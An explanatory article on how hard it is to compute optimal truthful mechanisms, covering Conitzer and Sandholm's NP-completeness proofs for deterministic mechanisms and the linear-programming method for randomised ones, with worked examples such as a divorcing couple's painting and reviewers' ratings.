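# How hard it is to design a game so that a desired outcome becomes its equilibrium

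## What does it mean to implement an outcome, and how is the difficulty measured?

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory and economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game. Most of game theory takes the rules as fixed and works out how self-interested players will behave under them. In mechanism design, an outside party, the organiser, looks for rules that will lead self-interested players to a desired outcome. Auctions, voting systems and taxes are familiar cases. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the foundations of the field.

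For decades, theorists designed rules by hand, guessing a set and then trying to prove that it had good properties. In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that a computer should search for the best rules afresh in each setting. They found that this search is NP-complete if the rules must be deterministic, but solvable in polynomial time if the rules may use chance. Understanding these results requires some terms from game theory and the theory of computation.

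### Games, equilibria and the organiser's levers

A game in its simplest form has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect can stay silent or confess. The payoffs below, from Conitzer's *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (2006), are years in prison with a minus sign. The row prisoner's payoff comes first.

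| | Silent | Confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Silent** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Confessing brings a prisoner 0 instead of −1 if the other stays silent, and −2 instead of −3 if the other confesses. Because confessing is better either way, it is a dominant strategy, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent. The pair (confess, confess) is also a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies where no player gains if only that player changes strategy. Many games have no dominant strategies, but every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise.

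Suppose an organiser wants both prisoners to stay silent. Implementing that outcome means making it the players' equilibrium behaviour. One way is to pay anyone who stays silent a reward worth more than a year of freedom, which makes silence dominant. Another is to forbid actions, but banning only one prisoner from confessing fails because the other still prefers confessing (payoff 0) to staying silent (payoff −1).

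The effect of changing the payoffs can be hard to predict. In a variant that Conitzer describes, the prosecutor dislikes the row prisoner and presses charges even if he alone confesses, so his payoff in that cell falls from 0 to −2. He no longer has a dominant strategy. But the column prisoner still has one, and once the row prisoner sees that his partner will confess, he does better to confess too, so the outcome does not change. If the prosecutor treats the column prisoner the same way, mutual silence becomes an equilibrium, because a lone confession now brings two years in prison. Mutual confession also remains an equilibrium, because a prisoner who switches to silence while the other confesses gets three years.

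An organiser can aim to make the desired outcome an equilibrium or, more demandingly, the only equilibrium. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026), which studies an organiser who replaces an old game with a new one at a cost, requires the outcome to be the only equilibrium because the organiser then knows exactly how the players will behave. Much of classical mechanism design requires only that the outcome be an equilibrium and assumes that the players will settle on the equilibrium the organiser prefers.

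### Private types and mechanisms

A designer has the most power when they can write all the rules from scratch. The difficulty is usually that the designer does not know the players' preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone knows everyone's payoffs, but a seller at an auction does not know what the item is worth to the bidders. Game theorists call an agent's private information about its own preferences its type.

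Conitzer and Sandholm's setting has a finite set of outcomes and N agents. Each agent i has a set of possible types Θᵢ, a probability distribution over those types, and a utility function uᵢ(θᵢ, o), which gives the value of outcome o to the agent when its type is θᵢ. All of this is common knowledge except the agent's actual type. A deterministic mechanism maps each combination of reported types to one outcome, o(θ₁, …, θ_N), while a randomised mechanism maps it to a probability distribution over outcomes. The organiser has an objective, often social welfare (the sum of the agents' utilities), and a target value G. The design problem is to decide whether there is a mechanism that gives the agents no reason to lie and whose objective is at least G on average.

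"No reason to lie" has two standard meanings. Write θ₋ᵢ for the types that the agents other than i report. A mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies if, for every agent i, every true type θᵢ, every false report θᵢ′ and every θ₋ᵢ,

uᵢ(θᵢ, o(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(θᵢ, o(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)).

Truth-telling must be best whatever the others report. It is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if the same inequality holds on average,

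E[uᵢ(θᵢ, o(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(θᵢ, o(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ))],

where the expectation runs over the other agents' types and assumes that they report them truthfully. (With a randomised mechanism, both sides also average over the mechanism's own random draw.) The dominant-strategy standard is the more robust. It survives wrong beliefs about the other agents, and even irrational behaviour on their part. The price is that fewer mechanisms meet it.

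Conitzer gives an example of how large that loss can be in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of the same thesis. A divorcing couple owns a painting, and an arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, keep it in joint ownership in a museum, or burn it. Each spouse cares little for the painting with probability 0.8 (type "low") and a great deal with probability 0.2 (type "high"). A low type values owning it at 2 and joint ownership at 1, while a high type values these at 100 and 50. Both types value the other spouse getting it at 0 and burning it at −10. The arbitrator wants to maximise social welfare but cannot use payments or randomisation.

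Under the dominant-strategy standard, the computer found nothing better than to ignore the reports and always give the painting to the same spouse. Under the Bayes-Nash standard it found this:

| | Husband reports low | Husband reports high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wife reports low** | joint ownership | husband gets it |
| **Wife reports high** | wife gets it | painting burns |

A husband of low type expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 if he tells the truth and 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 if he claims to be high, so he tells the truth. The threat of the fire deters him from lying, but only because he is unsure of his wife's type. If he knew that she would report low, he would lie and get 2 instead of 1, so telling the truth is not a dominant strategy. Expected welfare is 21.6 when the painting always goes to one spouse and 32.48 under the mechanism in the table. An arbitrator who knew both spouses'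 types would reach 37.28.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, for any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, there is a truthful mechanism with exactly the same outcomes. An organiser can therefore consider only truthful mechanisms, which ask people to state their type, without missing a better one. This holds even though real institutions rarely ask people for their type and instead let them bid, bargain or vote in rounds.

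The proof is short. Let the original mechanism map the agents' actions to an outcome, and let sᵢ(θᵢ) be the action that agent i takes in equilibrium when its type is θᵢ. Now put an interface layer between the agents and this mechanism. Each agent reports a type to the interface, which works out the equilibrium action for that type and enters it into the original mechanism. The combined system is a new mechanism,

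o_new(θ₁, …, θ_N) = o_old(s₁(θ₁), …, s_N(θ_N)).

Suppose agent i has true type θᵢ but reports θᵢ′. The only effect is that the interface plays sᵢ(θᵢ′) for the agent instead of sᵢ(θᵢ). The lie gains nothing, because sᵢ(θᵢ) was part of the equilibrium and so was already a best action for type θᵢ. Truth-telling is therefore dominant in the new mechanism if the original strategies were dominant, and a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if they formed one.

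For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, bidders bid less than the item is worth to them, since bidding its full value leaves no profit. Suppose a bidder who values the item at 10 bids 7 in equilibrium. In the truthful version, the bidder reports 10 and the interface bids 7 for them, so the same person wins and pays the same price.

This lets the organiser search only functions from reported types to outcomes, instead of every conceivable institution. The argument assumes that agents can make any report at no cost and can work out their best actions, and it fails where they cannot. It also guarantees only that truth-telling is *an* equilibrium of the new mechanism, which may have others. Conitzer offers the usual defence that the honest equilibrium is the natural one for agents to settle on.

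### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input length n. Exponential growth is eventually much faster than polynomial growth. At n = 60, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers as an example of a fast algorithm, since the number of divisions grows only in proportion to the number of digits. The convention is to count steps on the worst input of each length, so a problem can rank as hard even if most of the cases that come up in practice are easy.

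NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check, whether or not it is easy to find. One example is the independent-set problem, which is to decide whether a given network contains a given number k of points, no two of which share a link. Anyone given a list of k points can check every pair quickly. Finding such a list is harder, because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the size of the network.

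A reduction translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", with three terms in each clause. To reduce it to independent set, one draws a triangle for each clause, labels its corners with the three terms, and links every pair of corners that contradict each other, such as x and not-x. The question is then whether this graph has an independent set with as many points as there are clauses. Such a set must contain exactly one corner from each triangle and can never contain both x and not-x, so making all its terms true satisfies every clause. Conversely, if an assignment satisfies the formula, choosing one true corner from each triangle gives an independent set of that size. Any fast method for independent set would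 therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so independent set is at least as hard as 3-SAT. To prove that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem *into* it.

A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT, independent set and thousands of other problems are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), ranks this question, known as P versus NP, as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that no such algorithm exists. Nearly all hardness results, including those on mechanism design, depend on this being true.

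Some design problems appear to be harder still, and three further classes describe them.

- **#P** (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions. How many assignments satisfy "x or y"? Three. A count settles at once whether any solution exists, so counting is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P.
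- The **second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains questions with one "there is" followed by one "for every". Is there a value of x such that, for every value of y, "x or y" is true? Yes: make x true. Design questions often have this form, since the organiser wants rules such that, for every way the players might respond, some condition holds.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "there is" and "for every" can alternate many times, as they do in a long board game: is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move, and so on? An example is whether Black can force a win from a given position in Go on an n-by-n board, if play stops after n² rounds.

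### How the input is written down

These classes measure time against the length of the input, so a problem's classification depends on how the input is written down. A mechanism for N agents with n types each is a table with n^N cells. With ten types each, two agents need 100 cells and ten agents need ten billion. An algorithm that looks at each cell once takes time linear in the size of the table but exponential in the number of agents. Conitzer and Sandholm remark that hardness would hardly be surprising if the number of agents could grow without limit, because specifying the mechanism would take exponential space. They therefore prove their hardness results for two agents, where the size of the table cannot explain the hardness.

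An input that lists every type, outcome and payoff one by one is an explicit representation. The alternative is a compact one, such as a small program or circuit that computes a payoff on request. *Avoiding the Worst* notes that results in computational game theory (*Avoiding the Worst*, 2026)

 usually concern compact inputs, typically circuits of polynomial size that compute the players' payoffs. A circuit with 100 input bits can encode payoffs for 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of strategies. Hardness for compact inputs is thus weaker evidence of real difficulty than hardness for explicit ones: the problem may be hard only because a short description hides an exponentially large game.

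Compact descriptions are often the only ones available. For example, an auction of 30 items has more than a billion possible bundles, and no bidder will list a value for each. Conitzer points out that structured settings are harder than explicit ones of the same description length, but that a good structured description can be far shorter and an algorithm can sometimes exploit the structure.

### Designing, running and manipulating

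*Computational Aspects of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer, 2005) distinguishes three computational tasks: the organiser has to design the mechanism, someone has to run it, and the agents have to decide how to act in it. We can infer little about the difficulty of one task from the difficulty of another.

Running a mechanism can be hard even when its design is settled. In a combinatorial auction, bidders bid on bundles of items. If Al bids $2 for an apple and $3 for an apple and an orange together, and Bill bids $2 for the orange, the seller does best to split the fruit and collect $4. With many items and bids, choosing the winning bids is NP-complete. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a general method designed decades ago, makes truth-telling dominant by charging each agent for the loss it causes the others. Running it typically requires solving this problem once with all the bidders and once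 more with each bidder left out. By contrast, a mechanism written as an explicit table may take an enormous search to design, but running it only requires looking up a cell.

An organiser may want manipulation to be hard for the agents. John Bartholdi and James Orlin showed in 1991 that under the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates, it is computationally hard for a voter to find a false ranking that helps them. This may protect an election. The organiser gets no such benefit when designing the rules is hard, and may have to accept worse rules than the best that exist.

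## How hard is it to find the best deterministic mechanism?

Theorists have to prove only once that a general mechanism is truthful for a whole class of settings. In Conitzer and Sandholm's approach, a computer has to run a new search for every setting, so the approach is practical only if the search is fast enough.

### Why design a mechanism for a single setting?

The best-known general mechanisms only work with payments. They include Vickrey-Clarke-Groves and dAGVA (named after d'Aspremont, Gérard-Varet and Arrow), which makes truth-telling a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Both assume that an agent's utility is the value it puts on the outcome minus the money it pays. Such an agent is neutral towards risk, does not care what happens to its friends or enemies, and values a dollar equally whatever the outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm call this assumption "quite unrealistic". Payments may also be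 unavailable. Charging people according to how they vote is rarely politically possible, and *Automated Mechanism Design* notes that barter marketplaces do not allow side payments. A computed mechanism can do without payments, because the organiser enters whatever utilities the agents have.

The organiser can also use knowledge about the agents. For the divorcing couple, burning the painting when both spouses claim to love it works only because each spouse probably cares little for it, and no general-purpose rule would include that step. In a 2003 overview also called *Automated Mechanism Design*, Sandholm found it "astonishing" that standard auctions, which ignore such information, had lasted so long. He imagined a large company generating its purchasing rules from statistics on its suppliers.

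The most ambitious argument concerns the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It shows that any deterministic voting rule that can produce at least three different outcomes is either a dictatorship, where one agent's report alone settles the outcome, or open to manipulation, meaning that under some preferences an agent does better by lying. Conitzer and Sandholm expected such lying to spread among software agents, because an expert could write a manipulative strategy once and copy it to any number of them.

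But the theorem is about rules that must handle every preference an agent could have, and an organiser often knows that many of these will not occur. Suppose three reviewers rate a conference paper from 1 to 5, and each wants the joint rating to be as close as possible to their own. *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, by Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer, describes a reviewer who honestly gives a 3 and then sees that the other two gave a 4. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4. If she changes her rating to 1, the average falls to exactly 3. She could not do this if the conference used the median, which is 4 whether she reports 3 or 1. In general, a reviewer whose rating is below the median can change the median only by reporting a rating above it, which moves the result further from the one they want.

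The median rule is neither a dictatorship nor open to manipulation here. The theorem doesn't rule it out because each reviewer's preferences have a single peak and decline on either side. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that the median is central among the truthful voting rules for such preferences.

A theorist had to work that out, but the hope behind automated design is that a computer will find such escapes by itself, including in settings that no theorist has studied. This happened in Jameson and colleagues' reviewer example. They assumed three reviewers whose annoyance rises quickly as the joint rating moves away from their own and then levels off. When they asked the computer for the truthful mechanism with the highest total utility, it returned exactly the median.

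They also point out that a mechanism computed for one setting may be truthful only for the exact utilities that the organiser assumed, whereas the median stays truthful for almost any reviewers. For example, the husband who cares little for the painting tells the truth because he values burning it at −10. If he really values burning it at −3, claiming to love the painting brings him 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average, while the truth brings him 0.8, so he lies and the mechanism no longer works as planned.

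### Why insist on a deterministic mechanism?

People accept a coin toss in some situations, but Conitzer (2026) notes in *Open problem* that a randomised mechanism would not be acceptable in many real applications. Jameson and colleagues give practical reasons. Some of their computed mechanisms contained probabilities such as 0.9594 and 0.2202, which would be hard to justify to a reviewer whose paper is at stake. Someone, such as a programme chair, also has to make the draw at a definite moment. Nobody knows the result before the draw, and nobody may change their report after it. Otherwise a disappointed reviewer could alter a rating slightly to get a second draw.

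### The decision problem

In symbols, Conitzer and Sandholm's design problem asks whether some deterministic mechanism o meets the chosen standard of truthfulness and satisfies

E[g(θ₁, …, θ_N, o(θ₁, …, θ_N))] ≥ G,

where g is the organiser's objective, G is the goal value and the expectation runs over the agents' types. The objective can be anything that depends on the types and the outcome, not only social welfare.

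The problem would be trivial without the goal G, because a mechanism that always picks the same outcome is truthful, and so is one that always picks agent 1's favourite. For the divorcing couple, a goal of 22 is unachievable under the dominant-strategy standard, where the best expected welfare is 21.6, but achievable under the Bayes-Nash standard, where the best is 32.48. An organiser who could quickly tell whether a goal is achievable could also find the best achievable value, by raising G after every yes and lowering it after every no.

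For a fixed number of agents, the problem lies in NP because a proposed mechanism is easy to check. With two agents, the mechanism is a table with |Θ₁| × |Θ₂| cells. Under the dominant-strategy standard, the checker compares each agent's payoff from telling the truth with its payoff from each possible lie, in every cell. With ten types per agent, that makes 100 cells with 18 possible lies in each, or 1,800 comparisons. The Bayes-Nash standard requires fewer comparisons, each between two average payoffs. The checker then adds up the objective over the cells, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the total with G. With an unlimited number of agents, the table would be too large to check.

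Each member of the couple has two possible types and there are four possible outcomes, so a computer can find the best table by trying all 4⁴ = 256. With ten types each and the same four outcomes, there are 4¹⁰⁰ tables, or about 10⁶⁰. That number alone does not make the problem hard, since a clever method may avoid looking at most of the tables. But Conitzer and Sandholm's two theorems show that no method can find the best table quickly in every case, unless P = NP.

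### Dominant strategies and the independent-set problem

The problem is NP-complete under the dominant-strategy standard, even with two agents and social welfare as the objective. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by translating the independent-set problem into mechanism design. Given a network and a number K, they construct a setting where a truthful mechanism can reach the goal exactly when the network has K points with no links between them.

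Take a network with n points and m links. Each agent has n types, one for each point, all equally likely. A mechanism is then an n-by-n table, with a row for each point that agent 1 might report and a column for each point that agent 2 might report. Each cell has one or two outcomes of its own:

| The agents report | Outcome | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the same point | high | 2 | 2 |
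| the same point | low | 1 | 1 |
| two points without a link | neutral | 2 | 2 |
| two linked points | favours agent 1 | 5n² | 1 |
| two linked points | favours agent 2 | 1 | 5n² |

The high outcome gives every type a payoff of 2. Any other outcome gives an agent the payoff in the table if the agent's true type is the point that the outcome was made for, and −5n² otherwise. So if each outcome stays in its own cell, the high outcome is the only one that an agent could want to lie for.

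Choosing a point for the independent set corresponds to putting the high outcome in that point's diagonal cell, where both agents report it. The goal is

G = [2m(5n² + 1) + 4K + 2(n − K) + 4(n² − 2m − n)] / n².

Each link accounts for two cells, one for each order of its endpoints, and each of these cells is worth 5n² + 1 in total. The diagonal cells of the K chosen points are high and worth 4, the other n − K diagonal cells are low and worth 2, and all remaining cells are neutral and worth 4. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average.

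Consider three points a, b and c in a row, with links a–b and b–c. Here n = 3, m = 2 and 5n² = 45. The largest independent set is {a, c}. For K = 2 the goal is (184 + 8 + 2 + 8)/9 = 202/9, or about 22.4. The following mechanism reaches it (agent 1's payoff comes first):

| | Agent 2 reports a | Agent 2 reports b | Agent 2 reports c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 reports a** | high: 2, 2 | 1, 45 | 2, 2 |
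| **Agent 1 reports b** | 45, 1 | low: 1, 1 | 45, 1 |
| **Agent 1 reports c** | 2, 2 | 1, 45 | high: 2, 2 |

The payoffs in the nine cells add up to 202. The mechanism is also truthful. Suppose agent 1 has type b and agent 2 reports a. Agent 1 could get the high outcome by claiming to be a, but that gives it 2, while the truth gives it 45. Now suppose agent 1 has type a and agent 2 reports b. The truth gives agent 1 a payoff of only 1, but claiming b would lead to the low outcome made for b, where a type-a agent loses 45. When exactly one of two linked points is in the chosen set, the table gives the large payoff to the agent who reported the *other* point, because only that agent could get a high outcome by lying.

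Now suppose the organiser wants to choose b as well and puts the high outcome in the middle cell. In the cell where agent 1 reports a and agent 2 reports b, one agent gets 45 and the other gets 1. If agent 1 gets the 1, it can claim to be b, which leads to the middle cell and a payoff of 2. If agent 2 gets the 1, it can claim to be a, which leads to the top-left cell and also pays 2. Because a and b are linked, the organiser can't put the high outcome in both the top-left and middle cells without giving one agent a reason to lie.

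The organiser could remove the temptation by putting a high outcome in the off-diagonal cell too, so that both agents get 2 there. But this would reduce that cell's welfare by 42, from 46 to 4, while the extra high outcome in the middle cell would add only 2. The construction includes the large payoffs so that removing the temptation this way loses more welfare than it gains.

The last step is to show that *every* truthful mechanism that reaches the goal contains an independent set of size K, even if it puts outcomes in cells they weren't made for. Leaving aside the payoffs of 45 and −45, no cell is worth more than 4, so the nine cells together are worth at most 36, which is less than one payoff of 45. The goal requires a total of 202, so the mechanism needs at least four more payoffs of 45 than of −45. An outcome made for one linked cell cannot help elsewhere, because at least one agent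 then has the wrong type and loses 45, which cancels any gain. So each of the four linked cells must contain one of its own two outcomes. Two linked points then cannot both have high outcomes, as the case of a and b showed, so the points with high outcomes form an independent set. Each of these points adds 2 to the total, and the mechanism reaches G only if there are at least K of them. The same argument works for any n, because the small payoffs add up to at most 4n² and a large payoff is 5n².

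(The published proof has a small gap. It gives each point its own high outcome and counts a point as chosen only if its cell contains that one. A mechanism could use another point's high outcome there, since they all pay the same. Counting any high outcome repairs the proof.)

A computer can do this translation quickly, since even a network with 1,000 points leads to a table of a million cells and at most two million outcomes. So a fast method for finding the best deterministic mechanism would also solve the independent-set problem quickly.

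### Bayes-Nash equilibrium and the knapsack problem

The dominant-strategy standard applies to each pair of cells separately, while the Bayes-Nash standard applies only to averages, so an organiser can offset a cell that tempts an agent to lie with another that rewards honesty. Conitzer and Sandholm show that, despite this freedom, the problem is still NP-complete with two agents and social welfare as the objective.

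This time they translate the knapsack problem. Given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, the problem is to decide whether a bag that can hold a total weight of C can be packed with items worth at least D. For example, three items might have (weight, value) of (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5), with C = 5 and D = 7. The first two items together weigh 5 and are worth 7, so the answer is yes. All three together weigh W = 9 and are worth V = 12.

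In the corresponding game, agent 1 has one type for each item, and the probability of a type is the item's weight divided by W. Here these are 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. Agent 2 has two equally likely types, which can be called calm and keen. There is one outcome for each item, and two more that can be called skip and jackpot. The utilities are:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 if calm | Agent 2 if keen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
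| item 1 | 22.5 if its type is item 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| item 2 | 21 if its type is item 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| item 3 | 20.25 if its type is item 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| skip | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| jackpot | −9 | 4 | 225 |

In general, the formula for an item of weight w and value v is (v/w + 1)W, and the calm agent's payoff from skip is W. The jackpot gives agent 1 a payoff of −W, the calm agent W − C, and the keen agent W(2V + 1). The goal is G = WV + (W + D)/2, which is 108 + 8 = 116 in the example.

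When agent 2 reports keen, the organiser should always pick the jackpot, for a welfare of 225 − 9 = 216. When agent 2 reports calm, the organiser can pick either skip or the item for agent 1's type, which corresponds to packing that item. Packing an item raises welfare by the item's value. Item 1, for example, has value 3. It comes up with probability 2/9, so it contributes 2/9 × 22.5 = 5 if packed and 2/9 × 9 = 2 if skipped.

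Agent 2's incentive to lie limits how much the organiser can pack. A calm agent 2 gets 9 when the organiser skips and 0 when the organiser packs, so its average payoff from honesty is the total weight of the items left out. If it claims to be keen, it gets the jackpot, which is worth 4 to it. It stays honest only if the items left out weigh at least 4, so the packed items can weigh at most 5, the capacity of the bag. Agent 1 never has a reason to lie. Its report makes no difference when agent 2 is keen, and when agent 2 is calm, agent 1 gets 0 from lying and at least 0 from telling the truth.

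For each way of packing, the table below gives the calm agent's payoff from honesty, which must be at least 4, and the expected welfare if everyone is honest:

| Items packed | Weight | Value | Calm agent's payoff from honesty | Expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 9 | 112.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 114 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 114.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 115 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 116 |
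| 1 and 3 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 116.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 117 |
| all | 9 | 12 | 0 | 118.5 |

Packing items 1 and 2 just meets the truthfulness condition, with 4 on each side, and exactly reaches the goal of 116. The last three rows give more welfare, but a calm agent 2 would lie under all of them.

Withholding the jackpot from some keen reports would make lying less tempting, but the organiser cannot get round the limit this way because the jackpot is too large. Withholding it reduces expected welfare least where agent 1 has type 1, a case with probability 1/9. Welfare there would drop from 216 to at most 22.5, so expected welfare would fall by at least 21.5. Even if the organiser could then pack everything, expected welfare would be at most 118.5 − 21.5 = 97, far below 116. To reach the goal, the mechanism must therefore give every keen report the jackpot, and the items it packs must solve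 the knapsack problem.

The two proofs use different source problems because the two standards restrict the organiser in different ways. Under dominant strategies, choosing one cell can rule out another, just as choosing a node in the independent-set problem rules out the nodes linked to it. Under Bayes-Nash, an agent's willingness to be honest acts like the knapsack's capacity. Each packed item uses up some of it, so the organiser has to choose which items to pack. The knapsack game would not work under dominant strategies, because a calm agent 2 who knew that agent 1 had reported a packed item would always claim to be keen, which gives agent 2 a payoff of 4 instead of 0.

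### How much do the theorems prove?

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best deterministic mechanism in every setting. This is true even with two agents, explicitly listed payoffs and ordinary social welfare as the objective.

The hardness depends on the agents having many possible types. If two agents have at most three types each, the table has at most nine cells, so trying every combination of outcomes takes time proportional to at most the ninth power of the number of outcomes, which is slow but polynomial. Only one agent needs many types for the problem to be hard, since agent 2 in the knapsack game has just two.

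The theorems are about the worst case. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, the follow-up in which Conitzer and Sandholm ran their first experiments, describes the 2002 paper as a study of "worst-case complexity" and reports that standard optimisation software solved a variety of realistic examples. The games in the proofs are artificial, since real people's preferences are unlikely to copy the links of a network, with enormous rewards and penalties in the right places. The proofs don't show how often hard cases come up among the preferences of real bidders or voters.

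The knapsack proof is the weaker of the two in this respect, because knapsack problems are only hard when their numbers are long. A standard method solves them in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of items times the capacity, which is quick for a capacity of a million but impractical for one with a hundred digits. The hard games in this proof therefore have probabilities with more digits than any organiser could estimate. The independent-set proof does not need long numbers, since all types are equally likely and no payoff exceeds 5n². *Automated Mechanism Design* contains a later proof that also uses equally likely types and small payoffs. Only one agent reports a type in that proof, so the two standards coincide, and the problem is hard under the Bayes-Nash standard even without long numbers.

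A more serious limitation is that both theorems concern the *exact* optimum. In the three-point network, an organiser who ignores the independent-set problem and makes every diagonal cell low still gets a truthful mechanism with a total of 198 instead of 202, a loss of 2 percent. The loss shrinks as the network grows. With 100 points and 200 links, it is less than one part in 100,000, because the payoffs in the linked cells are far larger than the others. In the knapsack game, packing nothing gives 112.5 instead of 116. These particular games are therefore not hard for an organiser who would accept a nearly optimal mechanism. Much of the later work does not guarantee an optimum. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Conitzer and Sandholm's idea now has a scalable implementation, but "without optimality guarantees".

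In some other settings, even a rough approximation is hard to find. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) studies the sale of a single item whose value to one bidder can depend on what another bidder knows. In the paper's example, a country house is worth 100 to Alice if it is in good condition and 1 if it is not, but only Bob knows its condition. The house is worth 10 to Bob either way, because he plans to rebuild it. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest value, Bob can win by claiming that the house is in bad condition.

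Loiseau and colleagues allow payments and judge a mechanism by its worst case, the largest factor by which the winner's value can fall short of the highest value among the bidders. With two bidders, they find the best deterministic mechanism in time barely more than proportional to the length of the input, so designing a deterministic mechanism is not always hard, even when the agents have many types. With four bidders, the problem is NP-hard even to approximate. For any factor, such as 1,000, it is NP-hard to tell auctions where some truthful deterministic mechanism always picks the bidder with the highest value from auctions where every such mechanism sometimes picks a bidder whose value is lower by more than that factor.

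## Why does the problem become easy when the mechanism may use chance?

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the best mechanism can be found in polynomial time, under both standards of truthfulness, if the organiser may respond to each combination of reports with a lottery over outcomes. The search gets faster even though the set of possible mechanisms grows. The set still includes every deterministic mechanism, since a deterministic choice is a lottery where one outcome has probability 1.

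### The linear programme

Conitzer and Sandholm write the design problem as a linear programme, a problem of choosing numbers to maximise a weighted sum, subject to conditions that also involve only weighted sums.

Take two agents, and let p(o | i, j) be the probability of outcome o when agent 1 reports type i and agent 2 reports type j. These probabilities are the unknowns. Write q₁(i) and q₂(j) for the probabilities of the types, which the organiser knows. The organiser maximises the expected objective,

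Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₒ q₁(i) q₂(j) p(o | i, j) g(i, j, o).

Every cell of the table must hold a proper lottery, so p(o | i, j) ≥ 0 and, for every i and j,

Σₒ p(o | i, j) = 1.

Under the dominant-strategy standard, agent 1 must not gain from any false report i′, whatever agent 2 reports. For every i, i′ and j,

Σₒ p(o | i, j) u₁(i, o) ≥ Σₒ p(o | i′, j) u₁(i, o).

Under the Bayes-Nash standard, both sides also average over agent 2's type. For every i and i′,

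Σⱼ q₂(j) Σₒ p(o | i, j) u₁(i, o) ≥ Σⱼ q₂(j) Σₒ p(o | i′, j) u₁(i, o).

Agent 2's conditions are the same, with the roles swapped. The utilities and type probabilities are known numbers, and no two unknowns are multiplied together, so all the conditions are linear.

With n₁ types for agent 1, n₂ types for agent 2 and k outcomes, the programme has the following size:

| | Number | With ten types each and four outcomes |
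| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown probabilities | n₁n₂k | 400 |
| Truthfulness conditions, dominant strategies | n₁²n₂ + n₁n₂² | 2,000 |
| Truthfulness conditions, Bayes-Nash | n₁² + n₂² | 200 |
| Conditions that a lottery sums to one | n₁n₂ | 100 |

The counts of truthfulness conditions come from Conitzer and Sandholm and include comparisons of a type with itself, which always hold. A deterministic organiser with the same types and outcomes must choose among about 10⁶⁰ possible tables.

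Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time, which completes the proof. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in Khachiyan's method can grow with the number of digits in the input. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm without this drawback, which Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of operations needed to design a randomised mechanism therefore need not depend on how precisely the organiser states the utilities and probabilities.

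### Why fractions make the search easy

If an organiser tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two truthful mechanisms, the combined mechanism is also truthful, because any truthfulness condition that holds for both also holds for their weighted average. The truthful randomised mechanisms therefore form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The organiser can move from any mechanism in the set straight towards the best one, and the objective rises all the way, so a search cannot get stuck at a mechanism that is better than everything near it but worse than something far away.

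Deterministic mechanisms are isolated points in this region. To move between them, the organiser must switch at least one cell completely, which may give an agent a reason to lie unless many other cells change too. Linear programming finds the best point in the whole region, but its probabilities may be fractional, and rounding them to 0 or 1 can make the mechanism no longer truthful. An organiser who requires every probability to be 0 or 1 therefore still faces the NP-complete problem.

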